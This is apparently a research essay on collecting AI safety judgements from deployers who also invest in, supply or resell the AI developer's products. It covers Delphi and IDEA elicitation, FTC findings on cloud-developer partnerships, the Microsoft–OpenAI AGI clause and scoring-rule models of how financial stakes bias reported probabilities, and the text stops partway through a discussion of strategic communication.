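# Eliciting safety judgements from the deployers of AI systems: the effects of stakeholder roles and trust

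## What deployers are asked, and how expert judgement is collected

Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their own work or offer it to others, such as a hospital with a triage model, a tax office with a chatbot or a bank whose software agent pays invoices. They often learn things about the system that its developer, the company that built the model, does not know. The developer has the training records and its own test results, but the deployer sees the system in daily use. This includes near misses, such as a payment that a clerk stopped just in time, and workarounds, the extra steps that staff invent once they have learned where the system goes wrong. Regulators, insurers and researchers therefore have good reason to ask deployers how safe these systems are.

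Some deployers also own part of the developer or sell it computing power or data. When asked to judge the developer's product, they have a dual role and a stake, meaning that they could gain or lose from their answer or from the event in question. It also matters whether a deployer trusts the developer to be competent and honest about its system, and whether it trusts the elicitor, the person asking, to protect the answer and use it fairly.

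No published study seems to have measured how a stake or trust affects the safety judgements of deployers tied to an AI developer in this way. Any estimate of the effect's size has to come from other groups, and applying it to these deployers is an inference.

The demand for such judgements comes from a shortage of data. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) decided against using incident reports to estimate AI risk. They argue that there are too few for robust quantitative work, and that reports about existing models may be a poor guide to new ones. They instead used benchmarks (standardised test tasks) and asked experts. Deployers presumably have a good part of the missing evidence, either in their logs or in what their staff know.

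Someone who asks a deployer "Is it safe?" may want any of four things. The first is a record, such as how many unauthorised payments the agent attempted last year. Logs can confirm or refute the answer. The second is a probability of future harm. Logs can't settle a single forecast, but over many forecasts one can check whether events given a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. The third is a view on whether the risk is acceptable. A bank and its customers can agree that the chance of a bad payment is 3% and still disagree about whether that is acceptable, since the bank keeps the savings and the customers may have to try to get their money back. The fourth is a public endorsement, such as a quotation for the developer's website. An endorsement has consequences for whoever makes it, and it need not contain any claim that could turn out false.

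People often confuse estimates with value judgements. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a critical review of expert judgement in safety work, Rae and Alexander (2017) insist on separating the two, because experts should have a part in a decision only to the extent that they can contribute to it. A bank's knowledge of its own logs, for example, gives it no special authority over how much risk other people should bear.

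Rae and Alexander list three ways in which an expert might forecast better than a layperson: private information, an understanding of the causal mechanisms, and a general skill at extrapolating from the past. A deployer's claim to expertise rests mostly on private information, since it knows what its own system did recently but may have little idea why. Rae and Alexander are sceptical that experts have privileged information about the risk of major accidents, which happen too rarely for past statistics to be a good guide. They conclude that expert judgement plausibly merits special standing only where the causal mechanisms are local and well understood. A question about one bank's payments over the coming year comes fairly close to meeting that condition. The condition does not hold for whether AI agents will set off a financial crisis by 2030, and the bank's payments staff would have little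 to add on that question.

### From what the bank sees to what it says

Suppose an elicitor asks the bank how likely its agent is to make at least one unauthorised payment in the next twelve months. The answer depends on what the respondent sees, what they come to believe, and what they choose to say, and role and trust can affect all three.

If no unauthorised payment left the bank last year, that is only weak evidence that the annual risk is low. A year without one would happen 97% of the time if the true annual chance were 3%, and still 80% of the time if it were 20%. Near misses are much more informative. If the bank's controls caught 30 bad payments during the year, and they miss one bad payment in a thousand, the chance that at least one of the next 30 gets through is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. If they miss one in a hundred, the chance is 26%.

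So it matters a great deal whether anyone counted the 30. To count them, somebody has to log blocked payments, and the clerks who quietly correct the agent's drafts have to report their corrections. A bank that trusts the developer may spend less on checking and so notice fewer problems. A dual role could have the opposite effect, since a bank that supplies or part-owns the developer might hear early about faults at other customers.

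The bank knows about the 30 blocked payments but has probably never measured how often its controls fail, so it has to judge how often they do. If the developer promises that the latest update has fixed the problem, how much weight the bank gives that promise depends on its trust in the developer. The 30 cases can be read as warnings about the agent or as evidence that the controls work. Someone whose employer holds shares in the developer may find the second reading easier to accept, quite possibly without noticing. This is motivational bias, the distortion of a judgement by the respondent's interests or wishes, whether deliberate or not.

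When respondents then report their judgement, they may have reasons to give a different number from the one they believe. The head of payments may believe 3% but face a lawyer who worries about the regulator, or a finance director who worries about the value of the investment, and both will want a lower number. A bank that is negotiating a discount, or a department that wants more staff, gains by giving a higher one. Trust in the elicitor has most of its effect at this stage, because a respondent who expects the answer to leak will word it for the people it might reach.

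A bank could therefore report a figure of 1% because nobody logged the blocked payments, because it took the developer's word for the fix, or because the head of payments believed the figure was 3% but said 1%. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right from the number alone, and the three problems need largely different remedies. A promise of confidentiality may help the head of payments answer candidly, but it would not replace the missing log.

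### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Expert elicitation is a planned way of collecting judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. Two versions appear repeatedly in recent work on AI risk.

In the Delphi method, respondents answer separately and anonymously, usually giving reasons. The organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and each respondent may then revise their answers. This cycle repeats for a set number of rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the method is meant to reveal real disagreement while limiting the influence of conformity and status, and to resolve false disagreement caused by people reading a definition differently.

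The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi, and the name abbreviates its four steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question and the evidence and makes an estimate alone.
2. Discuss. The experts look at one another's estimates and talk them over.
3. Estimate. Each expert gives a second, final answer in the light of the discussion.
4. Aggregate. The organiser combines the final answers mathematically.

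The discussion serves to remove ambiguity in the wording, share evidence and provoke critical thinking, and the experts don't have to agree. They do talk to each other directly, which a classic Delphi avoids. This difference matters for respondents with a stake. For example, a head of payments who would type 3% into an anonymous form might not defend that figure on a call with the developer's engineers.

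The IDEA protocol uses a four-part question for each quantity. The bank, for example, would be asked for the lowest plausible probability of an unauthorised payment within the year, the highest plausible probability, its best guess, and how confident it is that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. According to Murray and colleagues, this format reduces overconfidence. Their methodology paper adds forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises for experts who are not used to thinking in probabilities.

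The analyst then turns the four answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve defined between 0 and 1, and treat the best guess as its peak. Suppose the head of payments gives 1% as the lowest value, 10% as the highest, 3% as the best guess and 80% as the confidence. A beta curve that peaks at 3% and has 80% of its weight between 1% and 10% has a long upper tail, so its mean, which is used to calculate the expected loss, is about 6%, roughly twice the best guess. If the same person lowers the highest value from 10% to 6% and changes nothing else, the mean drops to about 4%. Someone who wanted to make the system look safer could therefore cut the expected loss by nearly a third without changing the best guess, and a reader who compared only best guesses would see no difference.

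Combining several experts' answers reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they all share. If ten respondents err independently, their errors partly cancel in the average. If all ten hold shares in the same developer and each lowers their estimate by two percentage points, the average is also two points too low, and discussion may only make them more confident in it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that expert estimates can reflect personal biases, and they pool several experts as one safeguard.

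### How AI risk studies of 2025 and 2026 used these methods

The three most relevant studies asked experts of various kinds. None of them set out to question deployers as a group.

The smallest was a pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. It linked Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, to the step in a cyberattack on a large company where a criminal group creates and deploys malware. The experts were given a baseline 25% chance that the group would succeed without help from a language model. They then looked at five Cybench tasks of rising difficulty, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that task but none harder.

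The experts gave their estimates in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes per task. They had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it, which is little time for a probability that might one day inform regulation. Of twenty people invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded the responses of two experts who turned out to have misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts disagreed widely, and the remaining answers gave a chance of success of 30 to 35% with the models of the day (GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

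The organisers split the participants into two groups, separated colleagues from the same organisation, and included people from the public and private sectors in each group. This stops one employer's staff from dominating a discussion, but it cannot show whether employers differ. Seven complete sets of answers would be too few for any analysis to show much about that.

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They built nine models of different cyberattacks, each with estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts provided estimates for only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on smaller companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They completed two rounds in their own time,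 with an online workshop in between, moderated by experienced forecasters. The team asked each specialist for 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with a range and a written rationale for each estimate. To limit the number of estimates, the team did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

Even careful experts with no obvious stake gave uneven answers. Murray and colleagues checked whether people whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One participant gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. This much ordinary variation makes it harder to detect the influence of a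 commercial interest in a deployer's answers.

For the other eight models, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts. On the one model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%, and in some comparisons the human estimate of the added risk was more than ten times higher. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The technique also looks unpromising as a substitute for asking deployers, because a language model playing a bank's head of payments lacks the information in the bank's logs.

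The largest of the three is the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran monthly from September to November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, but could pick their top three concerns from the full list. They rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion). In the second and third rounds, they saw histograms of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before.

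Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the authors work there. Saeri and colleagues report that the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. The core research team declares no competing interests. Saeri and colleagues also say that some authors who served as panellists may hold positions in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, but that anonymous collection and aggregate reporting limit how much individual interests could influence the results.

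That last argument is only partly convincing. Anonymity makes it easier to be candid, and one respondent with a stake in the results, out of 272, cannot move an average far. But a stake shared by many respondents could still bias the average despite both precautions, and aggregate reporting would then hide it from the reader. The natural check is to test for an affiliation effect, a difference in the answers of experts from different kinds of employer after allowing for their other differences, but the published results do not include this comparison.

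Comparing answers by type of employer would have been hard. Of the 227 experts whose type of organisation is listed in the demographic table, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research bodies and nine at frontier AI companies. People rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 answered on a given topic. Proportionally, one or two of those 34 would have come from a frontier company. The table has no row for deployers, so a bank's risk officer would fall under "other company", with consultants and software vendors. The data are public, so someone could still attempt a rough comparison if the released files include each respondent's type of employer.

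Saeri and colleagues asked the expert panel to rate how vulnerable AI deployers are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. They define a deployer as an entity that implements AI systems in products or services, for its own use or for customers and the public. They list "AI infrastructure providers", who supply computing power, cloud services or data, separately because they wanted categories that do not overlap. But a company that rents a developer the machines to train a model, and then sells that model to its own customers, belongs in both categories. The panel judged infrastructure providers the least vulnerable of the actors it rated.

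## How customers became suppliers and owners of AI developers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both infrastructure providers and deployers, and each also owns part of at least one developer whose models it sells.

The most detailed public account of these ties is *AI Partnerships & Investments 6(b) Study* (2025), a staff report from the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency. Staff used the agency's legal powers to obtain internal documents about the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The report has many redactions, so it often describes a contract term without naming the partnership. According to the FTC, the findings are based on information staff had by September 2024 and public information up to January 2025.

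### What the cloud companies receive

In each partnership, the cloud company invests in the developer, and the developer commits to spending a large part of the money on the investor's cloud. Anthropic committed to spending at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, according to press reports that FTC staff collected, and OpenAI committed to spending "billions" with Microsoft. The staff call this circular spending. It limits what the investor can lose, because the investor keeps the data centres. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could use the equipment itself or rent it to someone else.

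One cloud company said publicly that one team had decided on the investment and a separate team had negotiated the cloud contract. But internal documents suggested that more than one company saw the two as linked. One of these companies listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

The investors also gain if the developer does well. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. FTC staff confirmed from internal documents that several of the partnerships included revenue sharing.

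Some cloud companies also have influence over the developers they partner with. At least one partnership lets the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gives the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff add that the partners have used their consultation rights to varying extents. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.

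The cloud companies also learn things that ordinary customers don't. Several have access to core technology, such as details of how the developer builds and tests its models. One saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and at least one partnership places engineers inside the other company's teams. A cloud partner may therefore know far more about a model's weaknesses than the bank in the earlier example, which is a good reason to ask for its judgement. But much of that knowledge is commercially sensitive, so the partner may not be free to share it.

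All three cloud companies also build their own AI models. One described its partnership internally as a bridge until its own model became competitive. In a blog post published with the report, the FTC asked what advantages the companies might gain from their "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant".

FTC staff did not study judgements of safety, and none of this shows that a tie has changed anyone's. They did study competition, but two of the five commissioners thought they had gone too far. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the contract terms but objected to the section on their possible effects, arguing that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions.

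### The deals of late 2025 and 2026

The sums have since grown. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. According to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was owed another $6 billion at the end of that year. OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*. A safety scare that took 1% off the value of Microsoft's stake would cost it about $1.35 billion on paper, before any loss of sales.

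The terms also change quickly. The April 2026 revision was at least the third since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Before it, Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* explains. Microsoft no longer pays that share, so it now keeps more of the money from each sale.

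Microsoft still receives 20% of what OpenAI earns from its products, even when they are sold through rival clouds, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). These payments run until 2030 and are subject to a cap. Because the companies revised their deal, a declaration of interests that Microsoft had written in March 2026 would have been out of date by May.

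Amazon, already an investor in Anthropic, completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI and holds roughly 5% of the company, according to a July 2026 Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI in turn agreed to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium AI chips, Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, and the chipmaker NVIDIA announced in November 2025 that they would invest up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion respectively in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

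These cross-holdings make incentives harder to infer. If Amazon warned customers about an OpenAI model, some might switch to Anthropic's, and Amazon would lose on its stake in OpenAI and gain on its stake in Anthropic. Microsoft also has more to gain from a rival's trouble than it once did. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft is building its own frontier models and is now free to compete directly with OpenAI.

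### The Deployment Safety Board

In *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, prepared for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it shared with OpenAI. The board's procedures dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and before the first release or product use of a model that reached one, it needed a safety review that included an assessment of its capabilities.

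Staff at the two companies prepared files for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. The files drew on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and on outside evaluations where the companies thought them appropriate. Several models, including GPT-4, went through this process. Microsoft then ran its own review of the model inside the finished product, with any extra safeguards in place.

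This arrangement is a sensible way to combine a developer's knowledge of a model with a deployer's knowledge of a product. Both companies earn money from a release, though, so they may share a bias towards approval, and their agreement is only weak evidence of safety. But Microsoft has a reason to be stricter than OpenAI, because it would take much of the blame if a model misbehaved in one of its own products, and its separate review gives it a chance to be stricter.

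At least once, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 without the board's approval, in its Bing search engine in India. The New York Times reported this claim by a former OpenAI employee in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024). Microsoft at first denied the claim and later confirmed it. The episode is little evidence of whether the board's judgements were biased, since Microsoft had not waited for one, but it does suggest that a review can fail because someone skips it, however candid its members are.

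Microsoft's description of the board is now three years old. OpenAI did not mention the board when it announced new partnership terms in October 2025 and April 2026, so those announcements do not show whether the board still operates.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a contract in which a great deal of money depended on a technical judgement about whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The judgement concerned capability rather than safety, but the case shows how a contract can give each side a financial stake in a technical judgement.

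*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement back to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The contract needed a more practical test of AGI than OpenAI's general definition. According to press reports that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. An accountant could check such a threshold, but it has little to do with what most people mean by general intelligence.

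In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. As OpenAI described the terms, Microsoft would stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods at that point, or in 2030 if that came first. Its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through Azure's programming interface would last only until AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI was verified. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute the declaration.

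The independent panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, but it had nothing to verify if OpenAI chose not to make one. OpenAI also did not say in its announcement who would choose or pay the panel's members. The Decoder remarked that the companies with the most at stake were the ones deciding the AGI question.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later, they revised the contract again. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but did not mention the panel.

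Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Irish Times also reports that the companies scrapped it. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no independent panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce reaching AGI. The provision for a panel thus seems to have lasted six months.

The companies solved their problem by agreeing that Microsoft's payments would no longer depend on what anyone concludes about AGI. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause. An elicitor could likewise make sure that no deployer's discount, payment or contract depends on its answer. The drawback of the companies' solution is that their contract no longer requires an independent judgement.

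### Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave eleven launch partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The unreleased model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws, and the partners were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

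The launch partners had different relationships with Anthropic. Amazon and Google had invested in it and sold it computing power, and Microsoft and NVIDIA had announced their own investments five months earlier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also resellers, because participants who used up their free credits could buy access to the model through their clouds. Anthropic channelled $2.5 million of its donations through the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they would benefit from a widespread belief that AI has made hacking easier. JPMorganChase, a bank, looks more like an ordinary customer.

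Anthropic presented its partners' early findings in the launch announcement. A company that contributes to such an announcement is giving a public endorsement, and it would be odd for it to complain there. Anthropic also decides what appears on its website and who gets access to its models. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from a lack of criticism in the announcement.

Praise for Mythos Preview's usefulness is also hard to separate from a warning about its risk, because both come from its skill at finding software flaws. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread to people who would misuse them. A partner who confirms that the model is very good at finding flaws both supports the warning and advertises the product. The usual assumption that a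 supplier or investor will play down danger does not hold here, because this danger makes the product look impressive.

The partners also know how the model behaved inside their own systems, which Anthropic may not. They could say from their records how often it touched a system it had no permission to test, how many of the flaws it reported were not real, or whether a proposed repair broke something else. General statements about the model's capabilities do not provide this information. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on the flaws that partners had fixed and the lessons it had learned, which is closer to what a safety researcher needs. But a count of repaired flaws measures the model's benefit much better than the trouble it caused.

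### A hospital with shares in its software supplier

A hospital can take on a dual role by supplying data. In *Sloan Kettering's Cozy Deal With Start-Up Ignites a New Uproar* (ProPublica and The New York Times, 2018), Ornstein and Thomas reported that Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had given the start-up Paige.AI exclusive use of its archive of 25 million tissue slides. Paige.AI was developing software to help diagnose cancer. The hospital also held shares in the company, as did the chairman of its pathology department.

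Suppose a regulator later asked such a hospital how often the software missed a cancer. The question would naturally go to the pathology department, whose chairman would have a personal stake as well as the hospital's. Many of the other pathologists objected to the deal, partly because the founders had received shares in a company that relied on decades of the pathologists' work. Someone with that grievance might judge the software too harshly. Ornstein and Thomas's report concerns the fairness of the deal and the use of patients' data, and it contains no evidence that anyone misjudged the software's safety. But it shows why an elicitor should ask about the respondent's own interests as well as the employer's.

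### Which way each role pushes

The table below lists the main incentives of each role. They are reasons to expect pressure in a certain direction, but do not show that a respondent has given in to it.

| Role | What may push the reported risk down | What may push it up | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | A high figure makes the decision to buy the system look careless and may worry clients or a regulator | The customer wants a discount, a repair or more staff, or fears liability for hiding a danger | Either |
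| Supplier | A growing developer buys more computing power or data | The supplier fears blame for helping to build a harmful system | Down |
| Investor | Bad news lowers the value of the shares | The investor wants the developer to fix a fault before an accident ruins the investment | Down in public, perhaps up in private |
| Reseller | Warnings reduce sales | Warnings protect the reseller if its own customers later claim for damages | Down, unless liability is large |
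| Competitor | Alarm about one model may spread to the competitor's own | Customers may switch to the competitor | Up |
| Public funder | Officials have to defend the money they spent | Officials have a duty to protect the public, or want a larger budget for oversight | Either |

The row for investors shows why it matters who will read the answer. An investor has a strong interest in finding out the true risk and may press the developer about it in private, but could lose money by publishing the figure.

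Most of the companies in this section have several roles at once, so their incentives have to be added up. For example, a hypothetical cloud company owns 5% of a developer worth $800 billion and is deciding whether to report a serious fault. It expects the report to reduce the developer's value by 0.1%, which would cost it $40 million, and to cost it another $20 million in resale profits. It also expects to gain $50 million from customers who switch to its own model and to avoid $30 million in legal claims. Reporting would therefore leave it $20 million better off. If it owned 27% of the developer and nothing else changed, the loss on its shares would be $216 million, and reporting would leave it $156 million worse off.

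Outsiders could seldom do such a sum with real figures, but even a rough attempt is better than assuming that every investor understates risk. The sum also describes the company, while the question is answered by an individual. An engineer who tests the model may own no shares, know little about the contracts and care mostly about avoiding the next outage, whereas the finance director knows exactly what the holding is worth. Only measurement can show how far either of them would shift a reported probability.

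## How a stake changes the probability that is reported

Even without measurements, simple models can show what determines the direction and size of such a shift. Suppose a bank and its head of payments both own shares in the developer of the bank's payment agent. The head of payments believes there is a 10% chance of an unauthorised payment in the next twelve months. Depending on how the elicitor asks, this person might report 4%, 18%, or nothing more precise than "low risk". They might also come to sincerely believe that the chance is 4%. The examples use invented amounts of money, so at most their patterns carry over to real deployers.

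### A stake in the answer

An elicitor can pay for accuracy once it is clear whether the event happened, but the obvious formula can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the payment falls in proportion to the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 10% chance of happening then expects to earn the most by reporting 0%, because they think that report has a 90% chance of being exactly right.

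A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a respondent with no other stake expects to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the quadratic and logarithmic rules as examples. Under the quadratic rule, the respondent starts with a fixed sum and loses k(r − x)², where r is the report, x is the outcome (1 or 0) and k sets how much money is at stake. Someone who believes the probability is p expects to lose k(r − p)² + kp(1 − p). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when r = p.

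Now suppose that a higher figure lowers the value of the respondent's shares, at a cost of c per unit of reported risk. The respondent wants to minimise k(r − p)² + cr. The derivative with respect to r is 2k(r − p) + c, and setting it to zero gives the best report:

r = p − c/(2k)

If k is $10,000 and each percentage point of reported risk costs the head of payments $12, then c is $1,200 and c/(2k) is 0.06. A head of payments who believes the risk is 10% therefore reports 4%. Lowering the figure by six points costs $36 in expected score but saves $72 on the shares.

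Doubling k would halve the understatement, so a large enough bonus could make the head of payments almost honest. This is hard to do for a company with a large holding. If each percentage point it reported cost a cloud company $1 million, the elicitor would need a k of $5 billion to limit the understatement to one point, and the company would lose more than $4 billion if the event happened.

An elicitor who knew c and k could add the six points back. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that a stake that grows linearly with the report loses no information while the best report stays inside the scale. But in this example everyone who believes the probability is 6% or less would report 0%, so no correction could distinguish a belief of 1% from one of 6%. The logarithmic rule would prevent this, because reporting 0% for an event that then happens brings an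 unlimited loss, but few respondents would accept that risk.

Often the stake depends on a yes-or-no decision. Lovén and Tarkoma study AI agents that report how confident they are before getting permission to act, and the same mathematics applies to a bank that needs a regulator's permission to run its payment agent. Suppose the regulator wants to approve only banks that believe their risk is 10% or less, approval is worth $36 to a bank, and k is again $10,000. Understating the risk by six percentage points then costs a bank $36, which is what approval is worth. So if the regulator approves every bank that reports 10% or less, banks that believe their risk is between 10% and 16% will report 10% and be approved.

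Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to lower the threshold for approval. If the regulator approves only reports of 4% or less, every bank that believes the probability is between 4% and 10% reports 4% and gets approval. Banks above 10% would expect to lose more of their accuracy bonus by reporting 4% than approval is worth, so they tell the truth and are refused. The regulator makes the right decision every time, although many of the reports are false. However, it has to know how much approval is worth to the bank. The method also fails in this example if approval is worth more than $100, because some banks above 10% would then gain by reporting 0%. Permission to run a profitable system is usually worth far more than any accuracy bonus.

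Another solution is to pay the respondent enough to cancel the stake. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor chooses the hall. The mayor could pay the forecaster the same amount whenever the ceremony goes to the park. The forecaster would then have no reason to prefer either place, and an ordinary scoring rule would work again.

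Boutilier shows that if the mayor knows the forecaster's interest only roughly, such payments can limit lying but can't rule it out. To use this method on an investor, the elicitor would have to compensate the investor for any fall in the value of its shares that its answer caused, and few regulators or researchers could afford to do so.

### A stake in the event

Now suppose the head of payments' answer will stay secret, so it cannot affect the share price, but an unauthorised payment would lower it. The elicitor offers a ticket that pays $1 if an unauthorised payment happens and asks how much the head of payments would pay for it. Someone who is indifferent to risk and believes the probability is 10% would pay 10 cents. A risk-averse shareholder with the same belief would pay more, because the ticket pays out when the shares have fallen, as insurance would.

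A common model of risk aversion, logarithmic utility, assumes that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the wealth. Suppose the head of payments has $100,000 and would lose $50,000 if the event happened. Writing wealth in thousands, the highest price this person would pay for a small ticket is:

(0.10/50) ÷ (0.10/50 + 0.90/100) ≈ 0.18

An elicitor who read that price as a probability would record 18% instead of 10%, even though the respondent neither lied nor made a mistake. The price reflects both how likely the event is and how much the respondent would need the money if it happened.

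The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler described this effect in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999). They analysed tickets like this one, scoring rules, and lotteries in which the respondent chooses between a prize that depends on the event and a prize with known odds. All three methods recover the believed probability if the respondent is indifferent to risk. If the respondent is risk-averse but has no stake in the event, lotteries still recover it exactly, and the other two methods come close when the payments are small. If the respondent is risk-averse and has a stake, all three can give the wrong probability. Smaller payments don't solve this, because 18% is already the figure for a very small ticket.

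Risk aversion distorts scoring rules even when the respondent has no shares. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* cites a 1970 result by Winkler and Murphy that, under the quadratic rule, a risk-averse person shifts their report towards equal probabilities for all outcomes, or 50% for a yes-or-no question. Someone with logarithmic utility and $100,000, who believes the probability is 10% and could lose up to $50,000 under the rule, would report about 15%. The known correction, according to *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), is to treat the score as an amount of satisfaction and pay the amount of money that produces it. This requires the elicitor to know how the respondent values money, which is difficult for one person and harder for a company.

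So the same shareholder might report 4% in public and 18% through a secret bet. A high public answer lowers the value of the shares, but the ticket protects the shareholder against a fall, so they would pay a high price for it. If the bets were public, both pressures would apply and might partly cancel out, so a figure near 10% would not prove that the shares had no influence.

The overstatement also depends on the size of the loss relative to the respondent's wealth. If the loss were 1% of wealth instead of half, the price would be 10.1 cents, a negligible overstatement. A competitor who stood to gain $50,000 from the event would pay only 7 cents. The problem is therefore most serious for founders and employees with most of their savings in the developer, and it disappears if the elicitor asks the question without attaching a payment.

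### Unpaid answers that nobody can check

Most questionnaires to deployers presumably ask plain questions and offer no payment. The formula r = p − c/(2k) would then predict that everyone with shares reports 0%, since k is zero and they lose no money by lying. But a regulator who expected that would ignore the answers, so the bank would gain nothing by lying. A better model has to include how the regulator interprets the answers.

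*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender talking to a receiver, who then acts in a way that affects both. The sender's message affects them only through that action, and the receiver knows how their interests differ. The paper concludes that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

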